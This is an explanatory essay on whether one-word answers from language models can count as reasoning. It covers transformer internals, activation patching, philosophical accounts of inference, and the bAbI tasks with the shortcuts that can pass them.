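# Do one-word answers count as reasoning? Simple synthetic tasks as evidence about language models

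## How a language model produces a one-word answer

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. To test whether these models can reason, researchers often give them small artificial tasks with a single correct word as the answer. In one task, the model is given a short story about people who pick things up and put them down, and it has to answer where the football is. In another, it is given a sentence about John and Mary that breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary".

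Researchers disagree about what has happened when a language model produces the right word. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *PatchLens*, a paper on showing non-experts how these models work, that users take the output for retrieval, reasoning or even thinking "when the process is none of these". By contrast, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a test whose questions require combining two facts, designed so that success would count as "definitive evidence for latent reasoning", meaning inference carried out in a model's internal activations without being written down. The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means and partly about what happens between the prompt and the answer, much of which can be inspected.

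### From the prompt to the word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. A short word is often a single token, but longer or rarer words take several. Lincroft and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Other models split text differently.

Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original vector and everything that the layers so far have added.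 For a model with 32 layers:

final vector = token's initial vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of layer 32

Whatever a layer adds to the running sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a much later layer can use an early layer's result.

Each token position has one residual stream, and attention heads and feed-forward blocks both write to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, mixes the contents of their streams according to those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the current stream. One set of learned numbers determines which positions a head draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. A feed-forward block works on each position separately. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only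 channel between components, across layers and across positions.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

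The scoring step is linear, apart from a rescaling of the vector, so the score for a word is a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum as the contributions of each attention head, each feed-forward block and the initial vector. Researchers who study one-word tasks rely on this breakdown to measure how much a particular head added to the score for "Mary".

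### Computation at every position

The model's layers operate at every position in the prompt, not just the last. The model also computes a full set of next-token scores at every position, although only the scores at the last one decide the reply. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who found it confusing that the model makes a prediction at each token of the input.

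Attention heads cannot draw on later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out. But by the time a late layer gathers information there, earlier layers have already updated the streams it draws from. A late head may therefore collect from the position of "football" facts about the football that other heads brought there from elsewhere in the story.

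In a single pass over a 20-token prompt, a model with 32 layers updates the residual stream 640 times, once per token at each layer. Each update adds the outputs of many attention heads and a feed-forward block. A one-word answer therefore takes many operations to produce, so it can't be ruled out as reasoning on the grounds that it comes from a single operation. But this doesn't show that the model reasoned, since a spell checker also performs many operations to produce one word.

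It is more informative to count how many operations can build on one another. Within a layer, the updates at different positions happen in parallel, so none can use another's result until the next layer. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Iteration Head* that the number of layers therefore limits how many times in succession a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can combine information across positions before it produces the next token.

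### Answering at once and answering in steps

Cabannes and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small multiplication. A model asked for 8 × 8 × 3 replies 210, which is wrong. When told to work step by step, it writes that 8 × 8 = 64 and 64 × 3 = 192, and answers 192. The written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. The example does not show how often models fail, and many current models would get this product right without writing out any steps.

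When the model answers directly, the network has one pass to produce the number. If it multiplies in two stages, some layers have to form a representation of 64 and later layers have to combine it with 3. The pass ends after the last layer, even if the computation is unfinished. If the model had replied 192, we could not tell from the answer alone whether it had multiplied in two stages, because it might have reproduced the product from its training text.

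With a chain of thought, the model spreads the work over many passes. It produces one token, the program appends that token to the input, and the model runs again on the longer text. If every number, sign and word in the written solution counts as one token, the final 192 is the fifteenth token, so the model produces it on the fifteenth pass. Once "64" is in the text, the next pass can use it from the first layer onward, just like the numbers in the question. Cabannes and colleagues compare the written tokens to the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that stores its intermediate results on a tape and reads them back.

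### What "only a single word" can mean

Someone who objects that a model gave "only a single word" may mean that the output was short, that the network ran only once, or that the question was easy. All three seem to be true in the football story, which is perhaps why people rarely distinguish them. In other cases, one can be true without the others.

A short reply can follow a lot of computation. Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer, and many products hide or collapse it. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted all the tokens that models generated on 100 maths problems, including both the reasoning and the final answer. GPT-5.5 averaged 6,723 tokens per problem at its medium setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 111,211 at its maximum. The graders compared only the final answer with the key. A single number at the end of such a run is the result of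 thousands of forward passes.

A model may do more than a single pass over the question even when it writes no readable steps before its reply. For example, a model that writes "Colosseum" as four tokens runs four times, once for each token. Researchers have also experimented with filler tokens, such as a special pause token, which mean nothing to a reader but add positions at which the network can compute. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews several studies of filler tokens.

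A model can also write a long answer to an easy question. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions, including some that converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. The right answer had appeared within the first 39 tokens.

A question can also require several facts and still have a very short answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give models unfinished sentences to complete. One requires the name of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A person might work this out by recalling that she was born in 1984, that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year, and that Los Angeles is in the United States. A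 model might take the same route. It might instead guess a country that often hosts the Games, or produce "United States" because that name and Johansson's often appeared together in its training text. Yang and colleagues call such routes shortcuts, and they removed questions that seemed answerable from names appearing together. Even when a question requires several facts, it takes further evidence to show that the model used them.

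The dispute is sharpest over answers that consist of a single word with no written steps before it. The word is usually a single token, which the network produces in one pass. Such answers can differ in how much inference they require and in how the network arrives at them.

### Looking inside: circuits, activation patching and logit difference

To find out how a model produced a word, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a tiny made-up circuit. In the example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a neuron, a single unit of a feed-forward block, becomes active if it receives both "Nobel" and "Peace", and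 raises the score for "Prize". The head and the neuron make up the circuit because no other component matters for this completion.

Finding this circuit from the outside requires measuring how strongly the model favours the right word. The usual measure is the logit difference, the raw score for the right word minus the raw score for a chosen wrong one. Suppose that in the imaginary model the wrong word, "Treaty", always scores 4, while "Prize" scores 9 when the neuron is active and 1 when it is not. On "Nobel Peace" the logit difference is 9 − 4 = 5. On an unrelated pair such as "Garden Window" it is 1 − 4 = −3. Under softmax, a difference of 5 makes "Prize" about 148 times as probable as "Treaty", and a difference of −3 makes it about a twentieth as probable.

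Activation patching then shows which components produce the gap. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, runs it on a second prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one, and sees whether the output changes. In the imaginary model the results would be these:

| Prompt | Activation put in from the other prompt | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace | none | 5 |
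| Garden Window | none | −3 |
| Garden Window | output of the neuron | 5 |
| Garden Window | output of the head | −3 |
| Nobel Peace | output of the head | −3 |

Patching the neuron's output into the "Garden Window" run fully restores the preference for "Prize", so that output is sufficient for the behaviour. Patching in the head's output has no effect, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" together with "Window" and stays inactive. The last row shows that the head is still necessary, since the model no longer favours "Prize" after "Nobel Peace" when the head's output is replaced with its output from "Garden Window". An experimenter who patched only into the unrelated prompt would have missed the head. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in each direction tests something different.

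The same operation works on a real model. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, a model continued "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They took the state at layer 20 at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer. The model then answered "Paris". This is only one example, but it illustrates the point about positions, because the state that changed the answer came from a word inside the prompt rather than from its end.

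One-word tasks suit these methods unusually well because the experimenter can name one right word and one wrong word in advance. For example, *For What Reason?* (2026) measures the logit difference between "able" and "unable". Taking the difference also removes influences unrelated to the task. In the sentence about John and Mary, a component that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change the difference, which reflects only how much the model favors one name over the other. Probabilities are a less consistent measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's score may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability.

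The logit difference can also mislead. It rises when the right word's logit goes up and also when the wrong word's logit goes down, so a patch that merely damages the model may look like one that restores the answer. Redundancy can make an important attention head appear less important than it was, because in some models a backup head takes over part of its work when researchers disable it.

The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about the country that Angela Merkel leads and another about the country that Joe Biden leads. Patching between them can locate components that deal with the two politicians, but not whatever makes the model answer with a country at all, because that part of the computation is the same in both runs.

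## What "reasoning" means and what each meaning requires of the output

Activation patching can show which components of a model raised the score for "Mary", but not whether this counts as reasoning. That depends on what "reasoning" means, and people who argue over one-word answers use the term in several ways. In some surveys, it means text that contains intermediate steps. Elsewhere it means a process that leads from premises to a conclusion, whether or not it is written down, and some philosophers also set requirements for whoever carries it out. For each meaning, we can ask whether a one-word answer could result from reasoning and whether the answer alone would show that it did.

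### Reasoning as a form of output

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put their definition into a formula. Given a prompt x and a context C, the reasoning of a model M is

T, A = M(x, C)

where A is the answer and T stands for the intermediate steps that the model generates on the way to it. Their example is a juggler with 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. Asked how many blue golf balls there are, a model may reply only that the answer is 4. With a different prompt it first writes that 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4. Both replies are right, but only the longer one contains a T.

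On this definition a bare "4" is not reasoning, whatever researchers might find inside the model. The definition is useful to engineers because it separates two ways of running a model that differ in cost and accuracy, and that anyone can tell apart from the transcript. It doesn't help decide whether the model worked out the 4 or recalled it. A model that recited a memorised solution, steps included, would count as reasoning, while a person who halved 16 twice in her head and said "four" would not. Wang and colleagues leave some room for exceptions, since they write that reasoning "typically" involves both parts and mention latent reasoning models as a separate kind.

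Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, criticizes this usage and traces the word through a series of influential papers. GPT-3's developers presented it in 2020 as a "few-shot learner". Wei and colleagues then argued that chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning, and Kojima and colleagues called language models "zero-shot reasoners". By then, Højer argues, reasoning had become "a function of the format of the model output". He objects that the field's own definitions instead describe thinking about a matter logically and systematically. One survey he quotes defines reasoning twice in general terms and later includes an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense.

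The complaint fits the formula of Wang and colleagues well, but other surveys don't require written steps. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe human reasoning as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge. They note that researchers usually judge this ability in models by their outputs on carefully designed tasks. They define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. By this definition, a model that answers "garden" when the football is in the kitchen fails at reasoning in a single word, so it would be odd to deny that a one-word answer can also be a success. But Song and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model does well on a test and then fails on minor variations of it, so one correct word proves little by their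 standard.

### Reasoning as a process

*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions that includes premises and at least one conclusion, from an inference, which is "a movement of thought". Boghossian's example has the premises that it rained last night and that, if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and the conclusion that the streets are wet. These sentences can be written down without anyone inferring anything. A chain of thought, taken as text, is an argument in this sense. It may or may not record the inference that led to the answer, and there is evidence that written steps can misrepresent that inference.

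An inference can also leave no text. In Boghossian's earlier paper *What is inference?* (2012), the person who remembers the rain draws the conclusion on waking up, and it affects which shoes he puts on. The paper starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's phrase "reasoned change in view". Reasoning in this sense requires beliefs but not speech, since you begin with some beliefs and, by reasoning, end up with new ones or without some of the old ones.

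The reference to beliefs is a problem for synthetic tasks, since nobody who reads that John picked up the football believes that John exists. Wright (2012) replied that people also infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, for instance to find a consequence that would show the claim is false. In his view, inferring means moving between propositions, and it only sometimes ends in a judgement. Boghossian's 2018 paper also includes suppositions. A reader can therefore infer where a fictional football is. Likewise, a model's failure to believe the story doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, though it might still lack anything like supposing.

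But "movement of thought" is too loose to separate inference from association, since a model that continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has also moved from one thing to another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys several proposals for separating the two without appeal to conscious reflection. Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations whose validity depends on their particular contents from those that apply the same procedure to any contents. The step from "curiosity" to "cat" depends on those words, whereas *modus ponens*, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", works the same way whether p and q are about rain, footballs or prime numbers.

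Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, require more than this. For them, inference is at its core a transition between language-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the cognitive system's architecture. Millière and Buckner also describe a more permissive view, designed with animals in mind, on which the representations may resemble maps and the rules may be rough heuristics. To reason in this minimal sense, a language model would have to use general, structure-sensitive procedures rather than replay memorised input-output pairs.

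All these proposals concern what happens between input and output. A model that located a carried object by a general rule would satisfy Shea's criterion even if its whole reply were "kitchen". Researchers can look for such a rule by changing the people, objects and rooms in the story, or by looking for the circuit that implements it. Millière and Buckner consider the evidence for reasoning in this naturalistic sense "increasingly suggestive", though they say it shows what transformers can do in principle more than what today's chatbots do.

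### The taking condition

Some philosophers hold that a general procedure is still not enough for reasoning. Boghossian imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought prompts the second, but the man does not treat his fun as grounds for believing in the suffering. Boghossian uses this case against Hilary Kornblith, who had described reasoning as transitions between representations based on their content. Kornblith's example was the piping plover, a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators from its nest but stops doing so for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless.

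Boghossian concludes that inference must satisfy the "taking condition", which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. The gloomy man fails this condition because he doesn't take any thought to support another. He would also fail Shea's test, since his habit works only for thoughts about fun. The example is therefore a counterexample to Kornblith's wording, but it doesn't show that inference needs a separate state of taking.

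In the clearest cases, meeting the condition involves explicit deliberation. A thinker considers something she believes, asks what else it gives her reason to believe, sees that a further claim follows, and accepts it. But Boghossian also wants to include children's inferences and quick ones such as the one about the wet streets. In another example, a boy called Jack is playing hide-and-seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He reasons that she would not have left it against the tree she was hiding behind, so she must be behind another one. He need not say any of this, and he may be too young to think in terms of premises and support. Boghossian says that in quick cases the taking is tacit. Without it, he argues, a thinker would merely find one judgement following another, and nothing would distinguish this "black-box process" from association.

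A critic could use that phrase to describe a one-word answer. But Boghossian's own solution makes the length of the answer irrelevant, because a tacit state can be present or absent whether the answer is one word or a page long.

The usual objection to the taking condition is that it leads to a regress, a problem that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose the thinker grasps a general principle, that whenever the premises of a *modus ponens* are true, so is its conclusion. If she inferred this principle, that inference needed its own taking, and so on without end. She also has to apply the principle to last night's rain. If applying it is another inference, it needs another taking, and she never reaches the conclusion about the streets.

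Boghossian appeals to intuition to explain how a reasoner arrives at the principle. It strikes her, without any inference, that such premises guarantee such a conclusion. To explain how she applies the principle, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. This general intention guides each stroke without any further inference.

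The tennis example is persuasive, but it weakens the case for treating taking as something more than a built-in rule. If a general state can guide a transition directly, it does much the same job as a rule in the architecture. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that transitions guided by such rules are sufficient for implicit taking. If they are right, it is an open question whether a rule that a transformer has learned in training could play this part. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that a theory of inference should not have to satisfy the taking condition, and should instead explain an analogue of Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it".

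Boghossian himself excludes machines, for a reason unrelated to speech. The inference he cares about must make the premises the thinker's reason for the conclusion, be open to assessment as good or bad, and be something the thinker is responsible for. Digestion can also go well or badly, but we don't blame people for it directly because they don't control it. We don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning either, he writes, only perhaps their designers, builders or users. By this test, neither a thousand-page proof nor the word "kitchen" is an inference when a language model produces it, but Jack's silent thought about the bicycle is. Boghossian limits his account to the kind of inference that matters for judging a person's rationality, and he grants that transitions sensitive to content may explain what people call inference in animals and machines.

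### Following a rule, and the part language plays

Broome's *Comments on Boghossian* (2012) gives an example that closely fits one-word answers. One person has to add 68 and 57, another has to pick a number at random, and both say "125". Only the first person's answer is right or wrong by a rule of arithmetic. Broome holds that to follow a rule is to be disposed both to act in a particular way and for that act to seem right to you relative to the rule.

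According to Broome, the essential part of "seeming right" is that you recognise the possibility of correction, and would stop regarding the act as right if you checked it and it no longer seemed so. It need not be a feeling. Someone who has learnt the multiplication tables may answer "54" at once when asked for nine sixes. She can check this later by subtracting 6 from 60, whereas the person who picked 125 at random has nothing to check. Broome counts her immediate reply as following the rule of multiplication, although she did no calculation before giving it.

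He also insists that mistaken reasoning is still reasoning. A thinker can misapply a good rule or faithfully follow a bad one. The right word is therefore not necessary for reasoning, and the random 125 shows that it is not sufficient either.

An experimenter could adapt Broome's idea to a language model by asking it to check a one-word answer using a second method. A model that kept its right answers and withdrew its wrong ones would have something like the disposition he describes, but a model that withdrew any answer as soon as the user sounded doubtful would not. Even a good result would not settle whether anything *seems* right to a model, since Broome treats this as an attitude and philosophers dispute whether models have attitudes. Millière and Buckner note that on accounts of reasoning that require beliefs and intentions, a model without them cannot reason, no matter how it answers.

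Broome's account of rule-following does not require speech. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, makes a better case for tying reasoning to language. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively in natural language have become good at drawing conclusions across many subjects, and he thinks the reason is compression. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Because language leaves out so much detail, a system predicting what comes next has far fewer possibilities to consider.

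If Rothschild is right, language may matter as the medium in which a system learns and represents its premises. A model that reads a story in English and answers "kitchen" already has that medium. Rothschild also cites Descartes, who thought that no machine could give a suitable answer to whatever anyone said to it. Descartes's standard requires suitable answers to a wide range of questions, and a series of very short answers could meet it.

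### Reasoning as stability

Højer describes a version of reasoning that experimenters can measure. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel κ, a function that takes a context x and gives a probability for every possible next token, so κ(y | x) is the probability of token y after context x. He suggests that if a model handles logic consistently, its probabilities should be stable in two ways.

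The condition he calls transformation invariance concerns changes to the prompt that preserve its logic, such as giving a character a new name. For every such change t,

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

The distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If ε is 0, the change has no effect.

Inferential invariance concerns the conclusion. Whenever y follows from x by a given rule of inference,

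κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

and this must remain true when the prompt changes in the ways just described. The larger δ has to be, the less reliably the model draws the conclusion.

Take a story in which John picks up the football and goes to the kitchen, followed by "The football is in the". An experimenter then replaces "John" with "Priya". With invented probabilities, the results might be these:

| Next word | Story with John | Story with Priya | Difference |
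|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| garden | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| any other word (as one entry) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20. This exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the model fails transformation invariance at that tolerance. It satisfies inferential invariance on both stories only if δ is at least 0.30. Yet "kitchen" is the most probable word for both stories, so a grader who looked only at the chosen words would give the model full marks.

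Both conditions concern the probability of the next token, so a one-word answer is the simplest case to test. Testing them requires many prompts, and longer answers would only complicate the measurement. If the experimenter replaces "kitchen" with "attic" throughout the story, its logic stays the same but the right answer changes, so a model that followed the story correctly would violate transformation invariance as Højer states it. The condition makes sense only for changes that don't affect the conclusion. A model that always answered "kitchen" would satisfy transformation invariance but fail inferential invariance whenever the football was somewhere else.

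Even a perfect score on both would not show how the model reached its answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database. A similar table for football stories could bring ε and δ to zero without any inference. Højer agrees that such measurements would only illustrate the kernel's stability.

### The argument from Markov kernels

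Højer nevertheless concludes that language models don't reason. A process has the Markov property if its future depends only on its present state and not on how it got there. A language model with a limited context has this property, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the text in its context window. Training makes those probabilities match the patterns in a body of text, but the training objective doesn't enforce logical rules. Any logical consistency is therefore a statistical by-product of the data, and it often breaks down. Højer takes reasoning to be logical and systematic by definition, so he recommends the word "inference" for what language models do.

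Højer's argument does not depend on the length of the answer. He points out that a model that writes many tokens applies the same kernel repeatedly. He accepts that a chain of thought lets a model compute more, but he does not regard the result as reasoning. Critics who accept written steps but reject one-word answers therefore can't rely on his argument, because it excludes both.

The Markov property alone does not rule out reasoning. A simple program that checks proofs also maps each input to an output without regard to its history, and it is plainly logical. Brains are Markov processes too, if we count the present condition of every cell as part of the state. A person's past affects what she thinks next only through the traces it has left in her, so her next state depends on her present one and on what reaches her senses. If being a Markov process ruled out reasoning, people would not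 reason either. A model's state is just a stretch of text, which is much poorer than a brain, but the process accounts of reasoning are about the computation that leads from one text to the next, and the kernel describes only the probabilities of those transitions.

The argument then depends on the claim about training. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that models only predict tokens, since that is what developers train them to do. This overlooks later training for other purposes, though that objection doesn't apply to base models, which researchers often use for one-word tasks. In base models too, the learning objective shapes the system but doesn't completely describe what it does. People can follow a proof, for example, even though natural selection did not select brains for valid logic as such.

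Human reasoning isn't stable in Højer's sense either. Millière and Buckner cite findings that people more readily accept an invalid syllogism if its conclusion is believable. People also do better on a well-known logic puzzle when it concerns underage drinkers than when it concerns letters and numbers. If reasoning required strict invariance, people wouldn't qualify. If it comes in degrees, as Højer's δ suggests, models must be allowed some instability too. Højer's switch to the word "inference" doesn't settle the matter, because Boghossian uses the same word for what he thinks machines cannot do.

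### Reasoning in appearance only

A related argument, made by Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, concerns abduction, the inference from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone finds the lawn wet and supposes that it rained. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a chatbot may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then pick the battery as the likelier cause. This looks like abduction, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the model only reproduces the form of explanations that people have written. They describe language models as having a stochastic core and an abductive appearance.

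They apply the same view to short answers. When a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon, they say, it gives the most likely continuation of the text and does not reason about the landing. In their view, extra text doesn't change this, because telling a model to think step by step makes it imitate the way people set out their reasoning, and the hidden tokens of newer models are still token completion. If they are right, a long answer is more misleading than a one-word answer like "kitchen", because it contains words like "because" and "therefore" that make readers think the model is reasoning.

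The word "stochastic" supports this argument less than it seems to. A forward pass ordinarily involves no chance, and if the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same word. Floridi and colleagues reply that the process is still effectively stochastic, because training starts from random weights and captures frequencies in text. But those are facts about how the model came about, and Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from them that the model cannot be reasoning now.

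The failures of models give Floridi and colleagues better support. They compare a successful model to a student who has seen so many worked solutions that he can match a new problem to an old one, but who fails when the format changes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) had earlier examined this type of argument in *Deflating Deflationism*, using the example of a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. They agree that this pattern should lower our confidence that he understands arithmetic. But a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. Similarly, people who can reason often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing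 that it was Noah.

The same caution applies to successes. Floridi and colleagues suggest that a model which outperforms people on a test may have met similar problems in training. That may well be true of a particular test, but each case needs evidence, and they don't show that it explains every success. They acknowledge that larger models are better at questions that combine two facts, and that some people would see this as a rudimentary form of reasoning, but they prefer to call it statistical inference. On the process view, the question is whether the model combined the facts by a general procedure, and calling it statistical inference doesn't answer that.

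### The meanings compared

The last column of the table shows whether a one-word reply can be reasoning, and the middle column lists what one would need to know to tell whether it is.

| Meaning of "reasoning" | What would count as evidence | Can one word suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps plus an answer (Wang and colleagues) | The steps in the transcript | No, by definition |
| Drawing conclusions from available knowledge (Song and colleagues) | Right answers across many tasks and their variations | Yes |
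| A general procedure that leads from premises to a conclusion (Shea) | Success with new contents, and the computation inside the model | Yes |
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion, and concluding for that reason (Boghossian) | Signs of taking, explicit or tacit, in a thinker who is responsible for the conclusion | Yes for a person; for a machine, no answer of any length does |
| Following a rule in a way that seems right (Broome) | Readiness to withdraw the answer if a check fails | Yes for a person; disputed for a model |
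| Stability under changes that preserve logic (Højer) | Next-token probabilities across many versions of a prompt | Yes, though Højer would call it inference |

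## The bAbI question-answering tasks

The football story comes from bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) presented in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A program writes the stories, questions and answers, and nearly all the answers are single words. Researchers have used bAbI to test reasoning ever since, so it is a good place to ask whether a system must reason to find the right word or can find it another way.

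### How the program writes a story

The program simulates a small world, much like a text adventure game. Characters walk from place to place, pick things up, put them down and give them to each other. Constraints keep the events coherent, so a character can't, for example, pick up something that someone else is holding. One run of the simulation might produce the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A simple grammar turns each command into an English sentence and varies the wording, so "get" may become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". The vocabulary has about 150 words, and a world typically contains 4 characters, 6 locations and 3 objects. The program tracks where everything is, so it can also supply the right answer to each question.

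Weston and colleagues limited most answers to a single word because marking is then "clear-cut", since an answer either matches the key or doesn't. They were not making a claim about how much text reasoning needs. The exceptions, which also contain no explanation, are the lists in task 8, such as everything Daniel is holding, and the routes in task 19, such as "west, north".

### What five of the tasks require

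The questions in Task 1 are about where a person is. For example, if Mary goes to the bathroom, John goes to the hallway, and then Mary goes to the office, the answer to "Where is Mary?" is "office". A single sentence contains the answer, so the system doesn't have to combine facts. It has to find the latest sentence about Mary. This is retrieval, made slightly harder by the earlier sentence that puts Mary in the bathroom.

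In Task 2, the system must say where an object is. In one example, John is in the playground, John picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. No sentence gives the football's location, so the system has to combine the fact that John has the football with the fact that he is in the playground.

Task 3 has questions about where an object was earlier. In one example, John picks up the apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. To work out where the apple was before the kitchen, the system must combine the fact that John had it with the order of his two movements.

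Task 15 tests deduction. In one example, sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, so Gertrude is afraid of wolves. The system has to combine a general statement with a fact about one animal, and ignore the story's statements about cats and mice.

Task 16 tests induction. Given that Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, the expected answer to "What color is Greg?" is "white". This conclusion requires all three facts and is only probable. Some stories support two answers, such as one in *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) with two white rhinos and a green one, followed by a question about the colour of a fourth rhino.

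In the first three tasks, a system could skip all this and name the last place mentioned in the story. We can check how often that would work on the example stories printed by Weston and colleagues, Creswell and colleagues, and Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues in *BABILong* (2024). We leave out one story because it has two people holding the same milk at once, so 16 remain. The last column shows the results of a slightly better rule for each task.

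| Task | Stories | Right if you name the last place mentioned | Right under a better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 (last place given for the person in the question) |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 (last place given for whoever last handled the object) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 (place mentioned just before the one in the question) |

Answering with the last place mentioned in the story is correct for two-thirds of the stories in tasks 1 and 2, whereas a random guess among six places would be right a sixth of the time. One of these correct answers is a coincidence, because John has left an apple in the garden and the story happens to end with Mary walking there.

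Short illustrations probably flatter the rule. Suppose that the last sentence of a task 1 story is equally likely to be about any of four people, and that each person is equally likely to be in any of six places. A quarter of the time, the last sentence is about the person in the question. The rest of the time, that person is in the same place by chance in one case out of six. The rule's success rate is then

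1/4 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 0.375

or 37.5%, which is still more than twice the rate of random guessing.

The better rule for task 1 is what the task requires, but the better rule for task 2 is a shortcut because it ignores people putting things down. If John dropped the football in the playground and walked to the office, the rule would give "office". None of the six stories contains such a case, so a system could get all of them right without keeping track of the object.

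Task 15 also has shortcuts. In a story that Creswell and colleagues print, wolves and sheep are afraid of mice, mice are afraid of cats, and cats are afraid of wolves. The four questions ask what one animal of each kind is afraid of. Someone who always answered "mice", the animal most often feared, would get two of the four right.

### What passing and failing were meant to show

Weston and colleagues compare bAbI to software tests. Each task checks one skill in the simplest way they could find. They postulate that a system capable of full text understanding and reasoning would do well on all 20 tasks. If that is right, a system that fails a task lacks something it needs, and it will probably also fail at real tasks that require the same kind of reasoning. But they acknowledge that a system that solves every task is not necessarily close to full reasoning.

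The same paper also expresses a more ambitious hope, that either failure or success on a task would "unequivocally provide feedback on" a system's capabilities. Later experiments have mostly undermined the idea that success does this.

The bAbI tasks are also meant to test whether a system can discover the solutions from examples. A programmer could solve task 1 with a few lines of code, but that would miss the purpose. The tasks therefore come in English, Hindi and scrambled English. A system that learned only from the examples should do about equally well on all three versions.

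They trained several systems on 1,000 questions per task and tested them on another 1,000. A score of 95% counted as a pass, a threshold that they call arbitrary. Some of the results, in percent, were these:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 15 | Task 16 | Mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | 36 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 43 | 34 |
| LSTM | 50 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 49 |
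| Memory network with two lookups | 100 | 100 | 20 | 74 | 27 | 75 |
| Extended memory network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

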